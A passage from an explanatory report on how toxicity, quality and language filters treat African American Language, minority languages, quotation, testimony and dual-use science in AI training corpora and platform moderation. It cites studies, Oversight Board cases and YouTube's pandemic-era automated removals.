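- Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts, about 10,000 had gone from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had gone the other way, so the number of toxic prompts had fallen by 49%. A developer who kept the same threshold could have removed about half as much text without changing any setting.

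Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access in February and will not help users move to another tool, saying that AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity service has fallen. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study how it scored those texts. But after the shutdown, nobody will be able to check how it would have scored a page outside that archive, or rerun a filter that depended on it.

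The comments Jigsaw released will remain in use much longer. One set, taken from Wikipedia, was used to train Dolma's hate classifier. Another contains about two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform, and Jigsaw used it in a public competition. Jigsaw ran the competition because it had found that Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Few companies publish such a failure, let alone invite outsiders to fix it, and Hartmann and colleagues rightly point out that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw was so open.

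Jigsaw published less about the annotators. Outsiders can measure the bias against AAL, but they cannot trace its cause without knowing who the annotators were and what instructions they followed. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative to Perspective, was also trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so a developer who switches to it still gets a model based on Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

### How much AAL is in the corpora

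*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of AAL in training data. The researchers ran the Twitter-trained dialect model over 12 open corpora and counted the documents for which AAL was the most likely variety. The share ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, a later and much more lightly filtered corpus. It was 0.12% in both Dolma and RefinedWeb. The range excludes FineWeb-Edu (0.0009%), which the researchers treated as a baseline because its builders kept only educational text.

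The upper end is uncertain because Deas and colleagues examined only samples of the four largest corpora, and for two of them the published percentages don't match the counts. In RedPajama-v2, they found 684,099 AAL documents among 176 million, which is 0.39%. The mismatch may come from averaging over files of different sizes, but either way AAL is well under 1% of every corpus.

The researchers call this underrepresentation relative to the US population. That is a demanding standard for written text, because AAL is largely a spoken variety and many of its speakers write in mainstream English. Comparing versions of the same corpus better shows what filters do. C4 had 447,032 AAL documents before Google applied the word list and 280,604 after, a loss of 37%, close to the 42% Dodge and colleagues found. The list also changed the kind of AAL that remained. Sentences without a form of "to be",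 such as "he running", were the most common feature of AAL in the unfiltered pages but much rarer in the filtered ones.

All these counts depend on the dialect model, which Deas and colleagues tested. Three native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics or language technology read 1,054 of the C4 texts that the model had identified as AAL.

| Model's estimated probability of AAL | Texts in C4 | Share with AAL features, according to annotators |
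|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

The model was least reliable when its estimates were highest. Many of the texts it scored highest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Only about 42% of texts had any AAL features, after weighting by the number of texts in each row. The true amount of AAL in C4 could be less than half the published figure, unless the model also missed a lot of AAL in other pages.

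In the filtered version of C4, the annotators thought 51% of the texts with AAL features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. They judged that most of these were not written by humans. The rest included companies imitating AAL in adverts and forum users exaggerating it. The model had also misclassified some Hawaiian Creole as AAL.

Song lyrics accounted for another part. About 12% of the AAL documents in filtered C4 shared a run of eight tokens with a collection of hip hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues consider this a minimum, since censored words and variant spellings would prevent a match. But eight tokens can be only five or six words, so some matches could be stock phrases.

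The evidence is much weaker for the abstract's claim that more than a quarter of C4's AAL texts may be inappropriate for a model to produce and may reinforce stereotypes. Annotators agreed about stereotypes slightly less often than chance would predict, with a kappa of −0.02 on about 14 texts per pair. The researchers wanted the annotators' personal reactions, so they gave them no detailed definition.

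### Whether filters prefer mainstream English

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters used or evaluated by corpus builders, including language detectors, Dolma's Jigsaw-trained classifier, several quality classifiers and language models that rate text. They took equal numbers of AAL and white-aligned English documents from RedPajama-v2, using only documents to which the dialect model gave at least a 0.8 probability of being one or the other. Thirteen filters gave the AAL documents lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good writing, which is surprising because Wikipedia's prose is formal.

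The annotators' check casts doubt on this result. Documents with a probability of 0.8 or more fall in the range where annotators found AAL features in less than a third of the C4 texts. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAL" documents in the test contained no AAL, and many may have been keyword spam that a good filter should remove. The same problem may explain the exceptions, because a list of musicians' names could look more like Wikipedia than an ordinary web page does. The comparison also used average scores, which don't show how many documents would fall below a filter's threshold.

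A second test used interview transcripts, lyrics and tweets to avoid the dialect model's mistakes on web pages. Eleven of the 16 filters gave the transcripts of natural speech the highest scores, and 12 scored AAL tweets higher than lyrics. This suggests that most filters penalise AAL's grammar less than they penalise the settings in which it usually appears online. But the test had no matching transcripts or tweets in mainstream English, so it can't show whether the filters treat the two varieties equally.

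The evidence is firmer for some individual filters. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language detectors are more likely to misclassify AAL as non-English, and the 2019 results show that toxicity classifiers are biased against it. Quality classifiers have the largest effect on how much text is lost, because they remove far more than the other two.

Two studies of quality filters identified groups of writers without guessing at dialect. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) applied a copy of GPT-3's quality filter to American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. *AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) collected 10.3 million self-descriptions from websites' "about" pages, inferred the writers' interests, occupations and locations from them, and ran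 ten quality and language filters on the sites. Some quality filters in effect selected for certain subjects, so a writer's occupation or hobby affected whether the page was kept. Some language filters missed English pages from certain parts of the world. Self-descriptions are better evidence about writers than a guess based on slang, although they cover only people who describe themselves on their own websites.

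### Does the filtering make models worse?

A biased filter matters only if the missing text changes the finished model. On this point, critics most often cite *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, by Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021). They used the Civil Comments data to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that had already finished pretraining, less toxic. One method continued the training on non-toxic comments. Two others steered the model while it was writing, one with a toxicity classifier and one with a second, smaller model.

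The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. They used harmless tweets in mainstream English, versions of the same tweets in AAL, and other harmless tweets that mentioned a minority.

| Test tweets | Original GPT-2 | Trained on non-toxic comments | Steered by a classifier | Steered by a second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream English | 62 | 156 | 133 | 95 |
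| AAL | 193 | 540 | 425 | 328 |
| Mentions of a minority | 129 | 425 | 555 | 384 |

Xu and colleagues describe the harm to AAL as disproportionate, which is true in absolute terms. The relative harm was only slightly greater, with perplexity rising by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 on AAL and 1.5 to 2.5 on mainstream English. Most of the gap was there from the start, because the original GPT-2's perplexity was already three times as high on AAL. The increases for minorities were larger, by a factor of 3.0 to 4.3. Stronger steering by the second model hurt AAL far more than mainstream English, and at the highest setting in the experiment, perplexity on AAL was almost 400 times as high.

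Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets with the original GPT-2's. They rated the detoxified models lower on AAL tweets, especially for staying on topic. For one detoxification method, they judged the detoxified model better at staying on topic only half as often when the tweet was in AAL as when it was not.

None of these methods filtered the data before pretraining. Hartmann and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues to argue that Perspective's errors make models worse at understanding the people it over-flags. But steering a model away from a dialect it has learned is different from training it on little of that dialect. Deas and colleagues did not train any models.

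*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a 2021 DeepMind paper, comes closest to testing every step. Welbl and colleagues trained language models on C4 after removing documents that Perspective scored as highly toxic. The filtered models produced less text that Perspective rated toxic, but they were worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. So filtering pretraining data for toxicity can reduce a model's coverage of a dialect, at least when the model is small by today's standards. The experiment did not measure whether the models gave AAL speakers worse answers. Nobody outside the leading labs can repeat it for those labs' current models.

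It is therefore unclear how much of this harm persists. Larger corpora help, since even a tiny share of a huge corpus is a lot of text. The dialect model labeled 3.1 million documents in Dolma as AAL, for example. Later training on conversations may also help. But developers may not notice the harm, because common benchmarks contain little AAL and some have used Perspective to grade models. If Perspective rates a dialect as toxic, a model that avoids the dialect gets a better safety score.

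Adding more AAL would not automatically serve its speakers either. Deas and colleagues mention a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote in mainstream English. Those users still need a model that understands AAL, and lyrics and adverts seem a poor source of training data for that.

### What debiasing achieves

A developer may want to correct a biased classifier without paying for new labels. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested several ways to do this on the larger of the two tweet collections from 2019. One trains a second model that uses only the dialect, so that the main classifier relies on it less. Others discard the training examples that are easiest to classify, because those tend to contain obvious cues.

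The researchers compared these methods with changing the labels. They used GPT-3 to rewrite AAL tweets in mainstream English, and if a classifier labelled the rewritten version harmless, they gave the original the same label. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAL tweets that had been labelled toxic.

| Training data or method | AAL tweets wrongly flagged | Flagged tweets by African American authors | Flagged tweets by white authors |
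|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Second model for dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Only the hardest third of examples | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Relabelling worked best, with little loss in overall performance, but it removed only about a quarter of the wrongful flags. The second model made almost no difference. Training on the hardest examples looked promising in the first column, but on tweets whose authors had reported their own race, it slightly widened the relative gap, from 1.74 to 1.84 times as many flags for African American authors.

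Zhou and colleagues warned against using their relabelling in practice, since GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAL and sometimes produces toxic text itself. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels, they agreed with an average of 84% of them. The team recommended hiring people who know the dialect. Current language models would presumably translate better than GPT-3 did, but someone would still have to decide which expressions are harmless and check that the model followed that decision.

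A corpus builder can also avoid relying on the classifier's output alone, for example by checking its errors separately for each dialect before choosing a threshold.

### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook

Platforms' treatment of different languages has been at least as contentious as their treatment of dialects. After fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram had deleted their posts. The Oversight Board called for an independent review, and Meta hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published its findings in September 2022.

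BSR found that, relative to the number of users, Meta had wrongly removed more content in Arabic than in Hebrew, and had wrongly left up more in Hebrew. Meta's software also detected potentially rule-breaking posts at a much higher rate in Arabic. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so it relied largely on users to report hostile speech in Hebrew. Another was that Meta's rules on terrorist organisations affect Palestinians more, since Hamas governs Gaza and the United States lists it as a terrorist group. BSR concluded that Meta's policies and tools had produced bias, though Meta had not intended it.

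Arabic dialects also differ considerably, and BSR reported that Meta may have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who did not understand the Palestinian dialect. Those reviewers were in much the same position as the crowdworkers who labelled AAL tweets. In another case, a contractor working from a US government list that named the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a blocklist. Al-Aqsa is also the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, where some of the events in the news were happening.

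Meta later built a Hebrew classifier, but having similar tools for different groups doesn't guarantee that the same threshold applies to each. In October 2023, after the Hamas attack on Israel, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Instagram normally hid a comment when its software calculated at least an 80% chance that it was hostile, and that Meta had lowered the threshold to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories to cope with a surge of hateful comments. A change that large would also have hidden many more harmless comments.

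### Languages in multilingual corpora

Corpus builders face the same uneven supply of tools across many more languages. Perspective covered 18 languages, and its scores were inconsistent between them. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 but the same insult in English at 0.97. A filter that applied one threshold to these scores in every language would delete harmless German text and keep abusive Hindi text.

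Setting a separate threshold for each language reduces this problem. *Apertus* removed 5% of the text in each of nine languages, so no language lost a larger share just because its classifier gave higher scores. But separate thresholds don't help dialects within a language. If the English classifier scores AAL too high, the 5% of English text removed will contain too much AAL. *Apertus* also trained its classifiers mainly on a dataset built from old public-domain texts, many of them scanned, and then used the classifiers on modern web pages.

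The corpus covers 1,811 languages, so toxicity classifiers exist for about one in 200 of them. The team applied quality filters to the 20 non-English languages with the most data and used neither quality nor toxicity filters on the rest. A bad classifier therefore can't misjudge text in those remaining languages, but any abuse in them stays in the training data, just as abuse in Hebrew stayed on Facebook.

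They still lost text for another reason. The quality filters kept only the best 33% of documents in the 20 large languages, and later the best 10%. To keep the languages in their natural proportions, the team randomly sampled the same share of documents from all the others. A language with 1,000 documents would have contributed about 330 of them in the early stages of training and about 100 in the last two. This treats languages equally, but it harms small ones much more than a language like French, which has plenty of web pages left after losing two thirds of them. A small language has few pages to begin with, and random sampling discards good ones along with bad.

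Before any of these steps, software has to identify the language of each page, and mistakes here can ruin a small language's data. Suppose a crawl of a billion pages contains 1,000 in a particular language, and a detector finds all of them but wrongly assigns 0.01% of the other pages to it. The resulting collection has about 101,000 pages, and only 1% of them are in the right language, even though the detector correctly excludes 99.99% of the other pages. A toxicity classifier does badly for the same reason when few documents are toxic.

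*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer et al., 2022) documents this problem in real corpora. Volunteers checked samples from 205 single-language collections in five public datasets. At least 15 collections contained no usable text, and in many others less than half of the sentences were acceptable. A model trained on such a collection could appear to support a language even if its training data contained none of it.

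Raising a language detector's threshold removes more pages in other languages, but also more pages in the target language, particularly those that are in a nonstandard dialect or mix two languages. For C4, Google kept a page only if its detector gave at least a 99% probability that the page was in English, while FineWeb required 65%. A strict threshold removes little mainstream English, because detectors recognise it easily, but it is more likely to remove pages in African American Language or Nigerian English.

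*FineWeb2* therefore set a different threshold for each language, based on the scores the detector typically gave to text in that language. For small languages, it also used lists of words that are common in the language and rare elsewhere, and discarded pages that had too few of them. Unlike a match on the Shutterstock list, a match on these lists helps a page stay in the corpus. The lists can still exclude a dialect if their words come from formal writing, which is often the only writing available. Bible translations and Wikipedia articles make up most of the text for many of the smallest languages in the corpus.

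## How should a rule treat quotation, testimony, medicine and dual-use science?

Even a classifier that understood every dialect would have trouble with pages that contain what a rule forbids but serve a purpose the rule was never meant to stop. A court report may quote a racist threat word for word, and a cancer charity may publish photographs of bare breasts.

Facebook got thousands of reviewers to apply its rules consistently by replacing value judgements with features that a stranger could see in a post. A post's purpose is rarely visible, so a platform also needs exceptions for purposes such as reporting and education. Each exception brings back some of the judgement that the detailed rules had replaced.

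### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Bananas have a peel", which uses the word "bananas", and a sentence about how many letters "bananas" has, which mentions it. Similarly, a man who shouts a slur at his neighbour uses it, and the neighbour who tells the police what he shouted mentions it. A mention can still upset people, but it doesn't express the hatred that a rule against slurs is meant to stop.

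An exception for mentions doesn't cover every harmless case, because some members of a group use a slur for each other as a sign of affection rather than as abuse. Linguists call this reclaiming the word.

### Syrian war footage on YouTube

YouTube's treatment of violent footage depended on context. Its director of public policy, Juniper Downs, said in 2017 that a clip of a terrorist attack could be news reporting from one uploader and glorification of violence from another. Applying that distinction requires knowing about the uploader as well as the clip.

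YouTube had relied mainly on users to report videos and on people to review them. It turned to machine learning after large companies withdrew their advertising because it had appeared beside terrorist propaganda, according to Tubefilter (2017). By August, YouTube was taking down over 75% of the videos it removed for violent extremism before anyone had reported them, according to a company statement quoted in VOX-Pol's *Vital Human Rights Evidence in Syria is Disappearing from YouTube*.

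Many of the deleted videos came from people documenting the war. The Idlib Media Center, which filmed in the last Syrian province under rebel control, lost three years of work. According to The New Arab, a co-founder of the Syrian Archive, which preserves such footage, said that a review of around 900 groups and individuals found about 180 closed channels. The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* (2017) puts the number of groups and individuals shut down at 900, which is probably a misreading.

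A Swedish murder case shows why investigators wanted the footage. Haisam Omar Sakhanh, a former rebel, claimed that the prisoners his militia shot had been sentenced to death after a lengthy trial. The prosecutor found YouTube videos of Sakhanh in the battle before the killings and obtained the militia's time-stamped posts from Facebook. They showed that at most 48 hours had passed between the announcement of the attack and the executions, too little time for the trial Sakhanh described. The court sentenced him to life in prison.

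YouTube restored some videos after complaints, and the Syrian Archive eventually helped restore more than 650,000, according to Rudaw. Much of the burden fell on outsiders like the Archive, which in 2017 had six staff and a budget of $96,000 and could help only with videos that someone knew were missing. Checking context also takes time, and real propaganda stays up in the meantime. Britain's prime minister was then demanding that platforms remove extremist material within two hours. Even the Swedish prosecutor told The Intercept that, as a citizen, he was "a bit relieved" when such images came down.

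An exception for journalists and human rights groups would not have protected all the evidence. The militia's Facebook posts were useful in court because they were the perpetrators' own announcements. The account was gone, but Facebook had kept the data, so the prosecutor could still get it with a subpoena. For material like this, keeping a copy out of public view works better than an exception.

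### Breast cancer awareness on Instagram

Facebook banned pictures of uncovered female nipples but made a written exception for breast cancer awareness. In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted an Instagram image containing eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, five of which showed nipples. A nudity classifier removed it. The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* found that the post plainly fell within the exception. Instagram's shorter guidelines, which the removal notice cited, didn't mention that exception. Facebook restored the post in December, after the Board had taken up the case and the October awareness campaign had ended.

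The Board thought the software had failed to recognise the Portuguese words for "breast cancer". Meta disputed this in its *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. It had seen people add "breast cancer" to posts to get past its filters, so it couldn't train the software to ignore every image with those words. Genuine awareness posts were also very rare compared with other nudity, so the software had few examples to learn from. Most exceptions share this difficulty, because they cover a small share of the material that looks like a violation.

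Meta improved how well its moderation software reads text in images and built a classifier for health content. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that over 30 days in early 2023, these changes sent 2,500 posts to human reviewers that the software would previously have removed. The changes therefore gave reviewers more work. The figure doesn't show how many of those posts the reviewers allowed.

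The mistakes continued in late 2024. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) covers 15 more posts from that period, six of them with drawings rather than photographs. Meta restored all 15 only after the Board raised them. Fifteen cases can't establish an error rate, but regular audits of a sample of Meta's automated removals would have produced one. The Board recommended such audits in 2021 and considers that Meta never addressed the recommendation.

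### The word "shaheed"

Facebook's nudity rule was sound, but software misapplied it. Meta's rule on the Arabic word "shaheed" was itself flawed, because a reviewer who applied it correctly would remove harmless posts.

"Shaheed" is usually translated as "martyr", but people also use it for victims of war, accidents and natural disasters, and as a personal name. Meta treated the word as praise whenever it referred to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals, and made no exception for news, neutral discussion or condemnation. The word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms. The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* gives examples of what the rule caught, including a complaint about the condition of a local road that bears a listed person's name.

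Meta reviewed the rule in 2020 but couldn't agree on a replacement, and in 2023 it asked the Board for advice. In March 2024 the Board recommended that Meta remove such a post only if it broke another rule or contained one of three signals: a picture of a weapon, a statement about carrying or using one, or a reference to an attack that appears on Meta's list. Even then, reviewers should allow reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. This is a sensible compromise because reviewers look first for features they can see, and have to judge purpose only in the posts that have them.

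Meta at first doubted that reviewers could reliably recognise neutral discussion in cases such as a post with a photograph of a listed man holding a gun. It tested the three signals on a sample of real posts and accepted the recommendation that July, according to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* reports that the number of daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5% after the change. News events could explain part of that rise, and the count doesn't separate mourning from praise.

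With this fix, some praise of terrorists will stay up. A minority of the Board would have kept the ban or made a narrower change, some because terrorist groups use the word to glorify killers and attract recruits. CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, also objects in *Shaheed* that the change lets prohibited content remain. The Board's own research found only two posts in support of Hamas among more than 12,000 public posts with the word from late 2023, but Meta had already deleted the posts it considered violations, so the research can't show how much praise the change would allow.

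### Separating harmful pages from pages about harm

A corpus builder needs similar distinctions. A model should probably learn from pages about suicide prevention but not from pages that encourage suicide, though both contain the same terms. *Towards Safer Pretraining*, by a team at Microsoft, proposes three labels. A page is "safe" if it has nothing to do with a harmful subject, "topical" if it discusses one without promoting harm, and "toxic" if it promotes harm or gives instructions for it. The team applied these labels to five kinds of harm.

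| Kind of harm | Topical | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | A history of riots | Promotion of racial hatred or terrorism |
| Ideological harm | Research on why people believe conspiracy theories | Deliberate health disinformation |
| Sexual content | Clinical advice on sexual health | Pornography and sexual exploitation |
| Illegal activities | Debate on drug policy, ethical hacking tutorials | Detailed guides to fraud |
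| Self-inflicted harm | Recovery programmes | Writing that romanticises suicide |

The "topical" label gives corpus builders the kind of written exception that their documents usually lack, and it gives annotators a rule to follow.

To build a test set, the team had GPT-4o search a million random Common Crawl pages for any connection to these subjects, which left about 50,000. The team chose pages on a wide range of topics from these and added unrelated ones, for a total of 491. Two in-house experts labelled each page separately, then discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines. They agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

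The team then wrote a prompt for GPT-4o to apply the labels, and trained a much smaller model, HarmFormer, on GPT-4o's answers for about 250,000 pages. The table shows how well each system found toxic pages.

| System | Source of the test labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the prompt, all harms | Experts | 87% | 79% |
| GPT-4o with the prompt, hate and violence | Experts | 73% | 61% |
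| Perspective, all harms | Experts | 80% | 51% |
| HarmFormer, all harms | GPT-4o | 88% | 81% |
| HarmFormer, hate and violence | GPT-4o | 59% | 44% |

HarmFormer's overall scores look slightly better than GPT-4o's, but they measure only how well it copied GPT-4o, including its mistakes. Both systems did much worse on hate and violence. The team traced this largely to pages that report a hateful statement or incident without endorsing it, and most of the pages HarmFormer wrongly flagged were of this kind. So the classifier was least reliable on the kind of page the "topical" label was supposed to protect.

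GPT-4o labeled 10.6% of a FineWeb sample as topical and 3.9% as toxic, so a filter that removed every page on these subjects would delete nearly three acceptable pages for each toxic one. For hate and violence, the ratio was about twelve to one. The test set had only 59 topical pages on hate and violence for 43 toxic ones, so precision on FineWeb would probably be lower than the 73% in the table.

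The team also tested the scheme only in English and did not train a language model on the filtered data, so nobody knows how much a model gains from the topical pages. Some labels are questionable too. The example given of toxic ideological content is a Reddit thread that, judging by its URL, asks with an expletive why conservatives are the way they are. That sounds more like rudeness than disinformation or radicalisation.

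### Written policies as prompts

The Microsoft team's prompt is a written policy that a model applies directly. Platforms are adopting this approach because they can change a rule by editing its text instead of labelling thousands of new examples. The approach would also suit corpus builders, since anyone can read a prompt and see which exceptions it contains.

However, models differ greatly in how they apply the same prompt. The Microsoft prompt, which the team had tuned for GPT-4o, caught 79% of the toxic pages with that model, 55% with Gemini 2 Flash, 23% with Gemma 2 and 3% with a small version of DeepSeek's R1. A lab that published its filtering policy would therefore also have to name the model that applied it, or outsiders couldn't predict what the filter removed.

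Models can learn to recognise mentions fairly well. Gligorić and colleagues tested models on counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose hateful or false statements and often repeat part of them. GPT-4 wrongly labelled 8.9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful, and Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20%. GPT-4 made this error more often on replies to hatred of Jewish people (12%) than on replies to hatred of women (1%).

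GPT-4 wrongly flagged replies to hate speech more often when the replies contained quotation marks (29%) than when they didn't (7%), even though quotation marks can signal that the writer is mentioning words rather than using them. Judging by the percentages, probably only seven replies to hate speech had quotation marks, so this is weak evidence on its own, but the same pattern appeared in replies to misinformation.

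The researchers then added a definition of use and mention to the prompt, gave examples, and told GPT-4 to reason step by step. Wrongful flags fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech GPT-4 caught fell only from 80% to 78%. GPT-4 is old and current models presumably do better, but running a leading model over billions of pages would be expensive, and corpus builders usually rely on much smaller ones.

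Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems from 2024 or earlier on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and judged by at least five members of the affected community. The systems agreed poorly with the majority judgment (kappa between −0.10 and 0.30), and for the N-word, agreement was mostly below chance. Some disagreement was inevitable because the annotators had been asked to assume that the author belonged to the group, information a filter usually lacks.

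One of the systems, Google's ShieldGemma, takes a written policy and estimates the probability that a text breaks it. Chance and Chang added to the policy a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. The estimate fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, as intended, but also by 0.06 for abusive ones. The paper calls this a uniform shift, which is a slight overstatement because the scores of reclaimed posts fell about twice as far. Still, a builder who added such an exception and kept the old threshold would risk letting more abuse through.

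### Dual-use biology

In the cases so far, knowing a text's purpose would usually be enough to decide how to treat it. It isn't enough for dual-use science, meaning knowledge that can be used for both good and harm. An educational textbook page on how a pathogen causes disease helps students and vaccine researchers, but some of the same knowledge could help someone who wanted to start an outbreak.

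The distinction between use and mention doesn't help identify dangerous information either. A writer can quote a slur to condemn it without insulting anyone, but quoting a dangerous method passes it on even if the writer condemns it. Conversely, a rant that threatens the world with plague may be malicious yet contain no useful information.

The Microsoft scheme has the same weakness in its category of illegal activities. It labels ethical hacking tutorials as topical and detailed criminal guides as toxic, but the two can contain identical commands.

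A rule for biology therefore has to consider what a page would enable a reader to do. Relevant factors include how specific the page is, how much it adds to what is easy to find elsewhere, and how bad the worst plausible misuse would be. Judging these takes a specialist, and even a specialist reading one page at a time may miss a hazard that arises only when a model combines many pages.

A developer might keep general explanations but remove detailed procedures for a short list of the gravest dangers. This would still remove some legitimate research. Deliberate over-removal is easier to defend here than for swear words, because one missed page could do far more harm. Experiments that compare filtered and unfiltered models could measure how much it improves safety.

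### A survivor's account and three filters

Suppose a local history website publishes a woman's 900-word account of moving to a new street as a child. She describes the house, the school and a neighbour who shouted a racial slur over the fence and called her family vermin. She quotes him in two sentences, and in the last paragraph she explains why she decided to write the account.

The rule Google used for C4 removes the page because it contains one listed word. The German phone model's version would keep it, since one word in 900 is well below its 0.5% limit.

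The effect of a toxicity classifier depends on how much text it scores at a time. Dolma's filter removed single sentences, so it would probably delete the two quotations and keep the rest. The model would then learn from a story about a child who is terrified of a neighbour for no apparent reason. The Microsoft team ran Perspective on 500-character pieces and scored each page by its most toxic piece, so their method would probably flag the whole account as toxic.

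A purpose-aware rule might read: "Remove text that expresses or promotes racial hatred. Keep text that quotes or describes it in order to record, study or oppose it." This rule would keep the whole page if applied correctly. But HarmFormer processes at most 1,024 tokens, and a 900-word page can exceed that limit, so it might never process the paragraph that makes the woman's purpose clearest.

The next table compares the likely results for her page with those for two hateful texts.

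| Text | Word list (C4's rule) | Toxicity classifier (by sentence) | Purpose-aware rule, correctly applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The survivor's account | Removes the page | Removes the quotations | Keeps the page |
| The neighbour's own post with the same words | Removes the page | Removes the abuse | Removes the page |
| A polite essay arguing that one race is inferior | Keeps the page | Probably keeps most of it | Removes the page |

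The word list treats the survivor and the neighbour alike and misses the essay. The purpose-aware rule handles all three correctly in principle, but people can exploit it. A racist website could copy the survivor's account under a mocking headline, much as other users labelled ordinary nudity "breast cancer", and the filter would have little besides the headline and the web address to identify the site's purpose.

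### Do exceptions matter when no speaker faces a penalty?

Wrongful removals arguably matter less in training data than on a platform. Under the "shaheed" rule, a wrongful removal also brought a severe strike that could quickly lead to suspension, and the Board worried that journalists would avoid certain subjects as a result. The Brazilian user's post was missing for the rest of the campaign it was made for. If a filter removes the woman's history page from the training data, the page stays online with the same readers, and the model can learn about racism from other pages. A builder might therefore prefer a simple, cheap rule and accept its mistakes.

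Exceptions also protect the people who later use the model. If a rule ignores purpose, the same error recurs on every similar page, so filtering can remove much of what survivors wrote about abuse while leaving polite arguments for racism. Developers now use language models as moderators, and a model trained on little testimony or reclaimed language may be worse at judging it. Chance and Chang could not establish whether gaps in training data caused the poor results on the N-word, but they consider them a possible explanation.

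People who build training-data filters rarely hear the kind of complaint that led Meta to add its newsworthiness allowance, so they have to think of exceptions before they run the filter.

The harm from leaving out an exception depends on how much the rule then removes. Losing a random tenth of survivors' accounts would do a model little harm, but losing nine in ten of the accounts that repeat what the attacker said would leave it with a much poorer record of what racist abuse is like.

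## What does a wrong decision cost, and what can replace deletion?

YouTube's software normally flagged suspicious videos for human reviewers, who cleared millions of them each quarter. In 2020 the pandemic sent most of those reviewers home. YouTube said in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* that it had chosen to let the software remove videos nobody had reviewed, and lose some harmless ones, rather than limit removals to what the remaining reviewers had time to check and leave more harmful videos up.

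### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube removed 11,401,696 videos in the second quarter of 2020, the first full quarter under this policy, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter*. MyJoyOnline gives the earlier figure of about six million, and Tubefilter reports the appeals.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About 6 million | 11.4 million |
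| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

YouTube said the removals had more than doubled from the previous quarter, although in these figures they fell just short of doubling. Reinstatements almost quadrupled. Appeals rose by 159,000 and reinstatements by 120,000, as if three quarters of the additional appeals had succeeded.

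The true number of mistakes was probably much higher, because users appealed fewer than 3% of removals. If only one in ten of the other removals was wrong, YouTube wrongly removed another 1.1 million videos and never restored them. Many of those mistakes would have affected few people. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views.

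YouTube tolerated the most mistakes in violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. It acknowledged that the removed videos included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently. It also reduced the harm from each mistake by putting extra resources into appeals. And it mostly stopped giving strikes for removals that no person had reviewed, so a wrongly removed video no longer put the whole channel at risk.

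YouTube's policy didn't last. YouGov reports that the company brought its human moderators back after the software proved overzealous, and that Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, said computers can't grasp cultural context and nuance as people can. In 2025, Meta made the opposite choice from YouTube's earlier policy when it raised its thresholds for removing posts and accepted that more harmful ones would stay up.

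YouTube weighed the harm to viewers against the harm to uploaders, while a corpus builder has to consider how each mistake affects the model.

### What a model loses along with toxic text

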